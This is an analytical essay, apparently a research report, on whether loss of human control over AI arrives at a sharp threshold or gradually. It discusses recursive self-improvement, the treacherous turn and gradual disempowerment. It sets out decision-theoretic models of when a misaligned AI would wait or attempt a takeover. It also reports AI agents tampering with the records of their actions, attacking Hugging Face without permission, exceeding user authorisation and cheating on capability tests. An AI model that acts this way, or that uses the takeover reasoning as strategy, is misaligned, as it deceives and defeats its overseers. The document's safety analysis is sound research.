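The leading developers have set their own thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI defined two levels of self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

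These thresholds are mostly about speed, which makes sense because speed determines how long people have to respond. But speed does not show whether the loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, large budgets can produce rapid progress while his multiplication number is below 1, and a loop whose number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress. A threshold that requires months of sustained acceleration can also identify the change only after those months have passed.

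Automation has advanced quickly by the companies' own measures. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. At OpenAI, the share of research computing devoted to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

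None of these figures measures how much faster research has become. If AI completed 26% of the work instantly, the other 74% took as long as before, and the tasks had to be done in sequence, the whole would be finished only about 1.35 times as fast. Current systems also still fail at some work that people can do. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 could not complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They still take full automation within a few years seriously, partly because if recent trends continue, AI would complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

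### Whether full autonomy is a real break

The same arithmetic is the best argument for treating full automation as special. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people do. Research goes 4.8 times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, 17 times as fast at 95%, 50 times at 99% and 100 times at 100%. Going from 95% to 100% speeds up research almost sixfold. If AI learned the last few tasks all at once, research could speed up dramatically within months.

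This is still a steep rise, not a jump, and it could come before AI research is fully automated, because people could concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do or find ways to avoid them. Burtsev's threshold does not require full autonomy either. AI research could become self-amplifying while people still check and approve the results, provided they do so efficiently. A fully autonomous system could also fall short of the threshold if most of its ideas failed when tested.

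Developers might cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose a gain of 1 at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain of 0.7 at that laboratory and, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's gains would die out in isolation, but together the two turn every gain of 1 into a further gain of 1.1. Burtsev shows in general that a research community can be self-amplifying when none of its members is. Monitoring each company separately for self-amplifying research could miss this.

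Human oversight weakens before AI research is fully automated. Someone who approves thousands of AI-written changes a day is formally in charge but understands few of them. Chan and colleagues argue that people who take less part in research lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to fix them. Full autonomy still seems to matter, since nobody is left who would notice a problem in the course of their own work. On current evidence, though, it is the end of a continuum, possibly a very steep one. Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to want a simple category, because a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's recursion must be able to say what counts as one.

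### Whether safeguards could keep pace

Rapid growth leads to a loss of control only if safeguards fail, and Hendrycks and colleagues give several reasons to expect that they would. People would have to begin a recursion with today's safeguards, which are unreliable, and could not test its later stages without running them. The AI would also keep changing, so no fixed solution would work for long. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that if people started a "full-throttle" recursion, losing control would be "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards.

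Chan and colleagues say that during the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This supports the claim that current safeguards are weak, but it does not show that faster research would make them fail. The incident also happened well before AI research was fully automated, which counts against the idea that the danger is low until then.

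The main reply is that AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working autonomously, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. If safety and capability research sped up equally, developers would solve each safety problem sooner, but at the same stage of AI development as they would have without the speedup.

The disagreement is therefore about how much safety work can be accelerated. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to develop, and AI research becomes ten times as fast. If all the work on the safeguard speeds up equally, it is ready in 0.2 years, during which AI advances by two years' worth of progress at the old pace. But if half the work is human review and waiting to see how systems behave in the world, and that half does not speed up, the safeguard takes 1.1 years and AI advances by 11 years' worth.

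The second case seems more realistic. A developer can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but measuring whether a system is trustworthy is much harder, especially if it might behave well only when tested. Legislatures and courts would be slower still. Chan and colleagues expect the gap to vary by field. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence. In biology, defence could lag because a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to be manufactured and given to one person at a time.

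Developers could also choose to go more slowly. The growth equations describe what happens if the computers keep running, but people could turn some off. Ord suggests limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. Chan and colleagues propose that governments prepare to halt particular research workloads in data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues warn specifically about a full-throttle recursion. The danger of fully automated research therefore depends on how people use it as well as on what the AI can do, and a developer that feared being overtaken might use it badly.

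The claim that people could not undo the result is true almost by definition once they have lost control in the strict sense. Before then, a developer that had kept its older models could go back to them, but it would have to know which ones to trust. Ord warns that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and fast recursive self-improvement might produce many generations before anyone discovered the fault.

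## The argument that the threshold is an AI able to defeat attempts to stop it

A second argument for a sharp threshold places it at the point where an AI could defeat attempts to stop it. This argument would apply even if AI improved slowly and people did all the research. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has reason to cooperate until it would win a fight against them, and then to stop cooperating. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

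### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this change a treacherous turn. He imagines years in which smarter driverless trucks crash less often and smarter military robots do less accidental damage. People reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, and it behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they release it. The trend was real, but it held only for systems too weak to gain by turning on people.

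An AI does better to try to seize control when p, its estimate of its chance of success, is greater than v, the score it expects if it keeps cooperating. The score runs from 0 for a failed attempt to 1 for complete success in its aims. If v is 0.6, the AI cooperates when p is 59% and makes the attempt when p is 61%.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a choice for each side: people either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Trust and cooperation can be stable as long as the AI would lose by fighting. Once it would no longer lose by fighting, conflict is the only equilibrium, because people who understood the AI's incentives would try to shut it down. Expecting a shutdown attempt also gives the AI more reason to fight, so the threshold could come sooner.

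*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that a game with one turn each is too simple, since people could show over time that they are willing to cooperate. This objection is good while the AI still needs people, but much weaker once the AI could win permanently, because people would have no later turn in which to punish it.

A treacherous turn doesn't always require a long deception. Bostrom describes an AI built to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful, but later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which achieves the same aim more fully.

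*Treacherous Turn*, an article on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes an AI's ability to take things by force from its ability to resist being shut down or having its goals changed. An AI with well-hidden copies might survive every attempt to delete it and still be unable to seize power, so people could lose control of an AI well before it could rule them.

### Only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into an earlier period, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and a later one, when it would succeed if it tried. Developers can test their methods only in the earlier period, but those methods have to work the first time in the later one.

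The comments on Boaz Barak's *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) reproduce a longer explanation by Yudkowsky and Soares. They imagine testing a co-worker, Bob, as the mock dictator of a town before making him the dictator of a country. The test reveals little because the townspeople could still overpower Bob, and he knows it. Researchers could try to make an AI believe it had a real opportunity to take over, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works and how that mind would change as it grew more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try when they understand a system well, but they don't think anyone understands AI that well.

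The problem of testing does not depend on a sudden intelligence explosion, though *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, ties the book's case to one. Even if AI took ten years to become strong enough to win, developers would have no safe way to find out what it would do then. More time could still help in other ways. One commenter on *the problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, guesses that three years of work with near-human AI would make a takeover about three times less likely.

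Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, expects developers to get many tries. In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, then manages a team, then governs a town and a province. Each job tests whether the methods that worked at the previous level of responsibility still work. Barak finds it very unlikely that every Bob would hide its intentions perfectly until the last promotion. He thinks AI could still be unsafe, since people might see one failure after another and not fix the cause.

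The two sides disagree mainly about how much the last harmless system would resemble the first dangerous one. One participant points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment need not matter. But an opportunity to seize power matters more than most changes of environment, because it gives a misaligned system a reason to act differently. Barak's many tries would give a lot of evidence about careless or impatient systems, but much less about patient ones.

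"Only one try" is also slightly misleading, because one success would not be enough. Another participant observes that developers who aligned one superintelligence would face the same test with a smarter one the next year. Even a small risk in each generation would add up over time, though more slowly if early systems helped control later ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes them five times richer, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone. The top rung is the threshold, and nobody knows where it is. Competition adds to the danger, because a company that stops climbing gives up the money without stopping the others.

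### Whether the premises hold

The argument relies on several premises about systems that do not yet exist. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They describe the idea that AI will surpass human control as highly contested.

First, the AI must have aims that outlast its current task. An AI that aimed only to pass today's test would gain nothing by waiting, so it would cheat today, while people could still catch it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could be useful for many aims, but they deny that every capable AI must seek power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn, including deception, awareness of their situation and strategic planning. A system could have all these abilities, however,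 without a lasting aim that conflicts with anyone's. Barak adds that developers can often trace lying and scheming to particular features of training, such as rewards for passing coding tests. That makes a stable hidden purpose less likely in present systems, but it is less reassuring about future ones, because developers want AI that can pursue a goal for months.

The AI must also be able to judge its chances. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post imagines an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day. If it acts when that chance reaches 23%, nothing happens for 22 days, and then it makes an all-out attempt. But an AI acts on its estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. If many misaligned systems exist, the first to act will probably be one that overestimates its chances, just as the winner of an auction is often a bidder who overvalued the prize. Barak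 therefore expects visible failures that grow in scale long before any AI could take over.

Others reply that an AI clever enough to have a reasonable chance of success would also be clever enough to wait. In their view, only a narrow range of ability would produce failed attempts, and a single new model might skip that range. If they are right, smaller steps in ability between models would make a failed attempt more likely to come before a successful one.

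Many versions of the argument treat all AI systems as one party. Barak objects that different companies build different systems, and that some would get caught even if they all made the same calculation. He also doubts that an AI already running a sizeable company would ignore its own goals and keep pretending so that a successor could take over. Bostrom, however, describes an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its programmers to give the next one similar goals. That expectation is more plausible for successive versions from one developer than for competitors' products.

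Systems with different aims might restrain each other. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies through which AI agents could hold assets, and predicts that other such companies would help check one that turned against people. But rivalry could also lead AIs to act sooner. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considers two AIs that could each win if they prepared for long enough. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so both have reason to act early, with worse odds. Rivalry may therefore make attempts to take control more common but each one less likely to succeed.

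The last premise is that human defences stay behind. Barak argues that people would also have increasingly capable AI to help them, and AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* likewise lists faster detection and response among the counterarguments to fears about speed. Eric Drexler, quoted in *Soft-hard takeoff* on Issa Rice's wiki, thinks that some group of people would have AI powerful enough to decide a conflict before anyone had to confront a highly capable AI. Still, defenders have to stop every attack, because the attacker needs to succeed only once. Defenders who rely on AI also need to know that it is on their side, and if it is a copy of the attacking system, it may fail them during an attack.

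### A threshold that moves

No fixed level of capability marks this threshold, because an AI's chance of winning depends on the resistance it meets. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that an AI needs only one form of attack that overwhelms the corresponding defence, together with enough practical skill to manage afterwards. It doesn't have to surpass people at everything. In biological warfare, for example, a small lead might be enough, and an AI could gain one during gradual progress. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reached a similar conclusion from historical analogies but later wrote that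 his argument contained a big mistake. Sotala's argument doesn't rely on those analogies, but it assumes that attack is easier than defence in at least one important field.

Sotala shows that the required level also depends on the AI's aims and needs. An AI that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might be willing to destroy civilisation, while one that valued the happiness of people now alive would need a gentler and probably more difficult plan. An AI that ran on electricity from power stations could not safely kill the people who operated them, though that protection weakens as people automate the stations.

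Two states could therefore reach the threshold at different levels of capability. Suppose that an AI of capability c has an even chance of defeating a state when

c + h = d,

where d is the strength of the state's defences and h is how much it has handed over to AI, all measured on the same imaginary scale. States A and B both have defences of 80. A has handed over 10 and B has handed over 30. An AI would have an even chance against A at level 70 but against B at level 50. Many copies working together would lower both figures.

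The threshold can also fall even if AI doesn't improve. If AI stays at level 40 and A's defences stay at 80, but A hands over another 2 points' worth of tasks each year, the AI will have an even chance in 15 years. The result is the same if AI and defences both improve by 5 points a year. A pause in AI development would be safe in this respect only if people also stopped handing over important tasks, or strengthened their defences to compensate.

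Rival governments could thus disagree about how dangerous a system is, and each be right about its own country. A shared limit on capability might be needlessly strict for A and too loose for B. But A could not ignore B's weakness, because an AI that took over B could use B's resources against A. Barak asks whether taking over North Korea would count as a takeover, and notes that most countries would not risk nuclear war to remove the regime there. An AI that controlled a nuclear-armed state might be protected in the same way, in which case every country would have a stake in how well the least protected nuclear state could resist a takeover.

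### A system with a 30% chance

Suppose an AI estimates that it has a 30% chance of defeating attempts to stop it, and expects its developer to replace it next year. If its successor will have unrelated aims and people will not otherwise give it anything it values, it gains nothing by waiting. It would do better to act now, even if its chance were only 3%. Sotala calls a world with many systems in this position "the wars of the desperate AIs".

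The answer changes if the successor might share the AI's aims. Let s be the probability that it does, and suppose the successor would have a 90% chance of winning. Waiting is then worth 0.9s. If a failed attempt would lead people to remove those aims from all later systems, acting is worth 0.3, so the AI should wait if s is more than one third. If failure would only halve the successor's chance of winning, acting is worth 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.45s), and the AI should wait only if s is more than about 0.51. If failure would not affect the successor, the AI should always act, because a failed attempt would leave it no worse off than waiting.

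A government that would respond forcefully to a failed attempt to take control gives a misaligned AI more reason to wait, and the system that eventually acts may then have a 90% chance of succeeding. A weak response encourages more attempts, though each is less likely to succeed.

People could also make cooperation worth more to the AI. *How to Count AIs* argues that an AI gains less by going rogue as its existing situation improves. If continued operation or legal property were worth 0.4 to this AI, it would not go rogue with a 30% chance of success. It would still do so at 41% unless people improved the offer, and owning property might help it reach that chance. The AI would also have to believe the offer, and *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* notes that AI systems currently have no recourse when people break their side of a bargain.

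If the AI does act and its estimate is right, people have a 70% chance of stopping it, but even a failed attempt could do harm. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million deaths or more, and an AI could have that much power and still lose. Stopping it also wouldn't prove that the same safeguards could stop an AI with a 95% chance of winning. If three AIs acted in successive years, each with an independent 30% chance of winning, the probability that at least one would win is about 66%.

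In this case, the risk to people jumps from almost nothing to 30% when the AI decides to act. If the AI waited for a 95% chance of success, the result would be much closer to the threshold picture, in which the risk jumps to near-certainty. If there were many AIs, each willing to act at different odds, the total risk could rise gradually even though each one turned against people suddenly.

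## The argument that control weakens by degrees as capability grows

The view that humans will lose control of AI gradually combines three claims. The first is that AI's abilities grow smoothly. The second is that failures of control also grow smoothly in number and severity, so people see many small ones before any large one. The third is that the harms from AI add up until society can no longer recover. People who hold this view often start from the fact that AI has improved steadily for years, but that fact supports only the first claim.

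None of these claims implies another. An AI planning a treacherous turn could improve smoothly and cause no failures until the turn itself. Harms could accumulate even if AI stopped improving. And someone could accept that capability grows smoothly and still expect people to stay in control.

### How smoothly capability has grown

The best-known evidence for the capability claim is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve to each AI model's success rate on tasks of different lengths (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work unsupervised.

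*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, so the trend does not seem to depend on a few tasks.

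The Epoch Capabilities Index shows similar growth across a wider range of tests. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the index, estimates that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while other models have gained 6.

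That difference makes it hard to draw a single smooth line through capability growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and the trend after it was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the data cannot establish which curve is right. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

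Equal distances on METR's chart may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A straight line on the chart could hide a period of easy progress followed by a real acceleration.

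The measure also has too few long tasks for the newest models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it was using in mid-2026, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

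METR's November 2026 update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress looks much less impressive on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and slower growth, than METR's chart suggests. This matters for loss of control because an AI would need judgement as well as coding skill to outmanoeuvre people for long.

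Whether growth looks smooth also depends on which models are counted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on access to Anthropic's unreleased models, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have described a single step up at Mythos and no other change of pace. Including the unreleased models makes that step part of an acceleration. A rival government that sees only released products may therefore be surprised by a jump that the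 developer had expected for months.

Individual abilities can jump even when the average does not. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how difficult a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is 15 to 40 minutes, though this is uncertain because Astra could do nearly all of their tasks. Developers supervise models partly by reading their written reasoning, so in this case the trend underpredicted an ability that directly affects control.

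### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated sudden jumps in ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, like adding three-digit numbers, on which small models did little better than chance and much larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the small models' results would not have predicted them.

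Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps in test scores came from the way researchers scored the tests. Some tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each symbol of a ten-symbol answer right 60% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 0.6% of the time. At 80% per symbol, that rises to 11%, and at 95% it rises to 60%. If the test gives partial credit, the same model appears to improve steadily.

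The reply is a good reason not to read a jump in a test score as a jump in the underlying skill. It is much less reassuring about control, because an escape attempt is rather like a test without partial credit. Suppose an AI must complete 50 steps to escape, and one mistake gives it away. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 7.7%, and at 99% in 61%. An AI that could correct its own mistakes would have better odds at every level of accuracy, but its odds could still rise steeply as accuracy improved.

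This is the main objection to arguing from smooth capability to a smooth loss of control. Even if METR's line stayed straight for another five years, the danger could be concentrated in a single year. By the same arithmetic, people might see the danger coming, since they could measure the success rate on single steps long before the whole attempt was likely to work. But to predict when the danger would rise steeply, they would have to know roughly how many steps an escape takes and how many mistakes an AI could make and still succeed, and nobody knows either.

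### Whether failures would grow with capability

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, made an influential case for gradual change in his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. He argued mainly that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would still be extremely valuable, so people would already be using it widely.

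The usual counterexample is human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees', but humans have accomplished far more. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains remained to be found once those abilities began to matter. AI developers aim for useful abilities all along, so they should leave fewer easy gains behind. This reply is convincing for abilities that companies want to sell, but less so for abilities that nobody deliberately trains, such as evading supervision, which could improve unnoticed as a by-product.

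"Takeoff speeds" is about the pace of change and leaves open whether people would stay in control. Christiano addressed that question in "What failure looks like" (2019), which describes two ways of losing control in a world where AI spreads gradually.

In the slower scenario Christiano describes, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI becomes good at goals that people can measure sooner than at goals they cannot. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, or a company might use it to increase profits that exist only on paper. People would notice some of these problems and introduce better measures, but AI would eventually learn to satisfy those too without achieving what people wanted. Human reasoning would gradually have less influence on events, and people might never agree on when it had stopped mattering.

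He called the other "going out with a bang". Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would do well in training. They would make themselves useful while that was the best way to gain influence. People could suppress these systems only while human understanding of the situation was better than theirs. Meanwhile society would come to rely on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could then set off a chain of failures that people could not stop.

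Of Christiano's two scenarios, only the "whimper" is gradual throughout, though he is often cited for the gradual picture. In the "bang", AI's influence and people's dependence on it grow gradually, while visible failures may stay rare and small because the systems have reason to behave well. The bang is therefore quite close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, except that it involves many systems instead of one and follows a long period of growing dependence.

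Stuart Russell says the "loss-of-control transition" is not sharp, but this is an expert's judgement, and he gives no measurement of how wide the transition is. According to Gardels, Russell believes AI is already capable enough to achieve its objectives even if people want something else. If that is his view, it is too strong for the evidence, since OpenAI was able to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

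Russell also recounted a conversation with the chief executive of an AI company, who thought governments would not step in until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The executive regarded this as the best case, because the alternative was a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. This best case depends on failures growing by degrees. If they do not, there may be no smaller disaster beforehand to make governments act.

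Control failures are measured much less often than capability, and the measured rates do not simply rise as capability grows. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what its user had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time. The more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. This is the developer's own test, and it measures a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about and had strong reason to fix. A model could improve on this test and get worse on another. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that every gain in capability reduces control, because developers also learn from failures.

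### Harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the fullest statement of the accumulation claim in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper contrasts two ways in which AI could lead to human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, typically the creation of a misaligned superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover, which can happen even if no single AI system is especially powerful.

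Her example is set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Hackers can easily break into household devices. Each problem makes the others worse, since people who distrust the news and their government are harder to organise in an emergency. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and countries struggling at home cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

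So this gradual path ends in a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh compares it to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure, and she notes that a branch of mathematics called catastrophe theory studies how gradual changes can cause abrupt ones. For example, suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and falls by 3 points a year, and a shock is fatal if it exceeds the remaining resilience. The society could survive a shock of 39 in any of the first twenty years, but the same shock would destroy it in the twenty-first. This path also has a threshold, but it is a level of social weakness that doesn't correspond to any particular level of AI capability.

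Kasirzadeh's example is less persuasive than her mechanism. She argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a weakened society, but her example is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. An attack that large would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated harms. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its effects on economies. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread but not why recovery would be impossible, and most of the world did recover from the pandemic.

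On the accumulation view, people could lose control without any collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people hand over important decisions, gradually lose real influence and finally lose any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous. They stress that delegation alone does not prove that this has happened, since people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. The critical moment on this path is when the last workable way to regain influence disappears, and people could easily miss it.

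### Gradual change without loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, accept gradual change but draw a much more hopeful conclusion. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They intend the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

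Their argument relies on distinguishing three stages that people often confuse. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions adopt those products and change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. In a talk titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan emphasises the large gap between models and products, since a test of a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. A hospital, for example, has to establish that a system is safe, retrain staff and decide who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does not remove those steps. In a companion essay, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

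They expect the effects to unfold over decades, and according to a course page from Aalborg University, they believe existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. They think people do not need to be cleverer than the AI to control it, because they can limit its access, audit it and keep the ability to override it. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

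Some recent evidence supports their view. In METR's latest results, models did much worse when success depended on judgement, which Kapoor said did not surprise him. METR also found that human researchers at Anthropic still controlled the research, even though AI had sped it up considerably.

But slow adoption by hospitals and courts does little to slow AI developers, who can use a new model long before they release it. Anthropic employees who use its most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. Such self-reports are probably far too high, but they show that adoption inside a laboratory does not take decades. Slow diffusion also limits only what people choose to do with AI, so it did not restrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger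 for the economy than for systems that act on their own, and slow diffusion cannot fully support their claim that there is no threshold for sudden impacts. Their forecast also assumes that institutions remain free to be cautious, which competition between states could change.

### What would tell the claims apart

The capability claim is the easiest to test. Forecasters can publish predictions for the next generation of models, including their individual abilities, and see how far off they were. If most abilities arrive roughly when predicted, capability is growing smoothly enough for practical purposes. A few more surprises like Astra's unwritten reasoning would be strong evidence that the averages are misleading.

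Testing the claim that control fails by degrees would require a record of control failures relative to AI use, including the time and expense of regaining control each time. Capability scores can't provide this. If the claim is right, moderately severe failures should appear before the worst ones, and regaining control should become steadily harder as models improve. A decline in failures would be ambiguous, because it could mean that systems were well controlled or that they were waiting for a better opportunity. The most informative cases would be ones where an AI actively resisted and people still stopped it, because they would show how close people came to losing control.

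To test the accumulation claim, researchers would have to track how society changes while AI capability stays the same. Suppose an AI outage disrupts a country's hospitals for two days in 2027, and an outage of the same size disrupts them for two weeks in 2032, although the hospitals still use equally capable AI. The country would have become less able to do without AI. If AI became far more capable and recovery still took two days, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how institutions adapt, though it would reveal little about an AI deliberately trying to prevent recovery.

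## States handing decisions to AI under competitive pressure

A government that fears a rival may feel pressure to adopt AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it lost control of its own functions even though every AI system did what officials asked, that would be gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any seizure of power.

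### From dependence to loss of authority

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "erosion of control" that begins with dependence. AI first writes emails and handles routine administration, then runs complex projects and supervises whole departments. Once AI sets the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up. Suppose analysts at a cyber defence agency used to examine 200 warnings a day, and AI now finds 20,000. The agency would need AI to sort them as well.

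Dependence then turns into entanglement, as people lose the skills they would need to take over again and other parts of society come to rely on the automated work. The agency's experienced analysts retire, and the banks and power companies it protects build their own procedures around its instant responses. Switching the AI off would now disrupt those companies as well as the agency.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the last stage the cession of authority, in which officials still have the legal power to switch off the country's automated defences but are afraid to use it. Each decision that led to this stage was sensible because it saved time or money.

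Rivalry matters most at this last stage. A country with no enemies could also become dependent on AI, but it could accept a few bad months while it rebuilt its human workforce, whereas a country that expected an attack during those months could not. Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how long the process would take. They do not expect it to be smooth throughout, since automation that was once incremental may hit entire sectors at once.

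### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why a state might stop serving its people once it no longer needed them. People influence a state deliberately when they vote or protest. They also influence it by being necessary, since a state that relies on their work has to keep them reasonably well educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a state without it.

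Competing states had reason to build schools and extend political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to help them prosper. Even a totalitarian state needs people to serve as soldiers and police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

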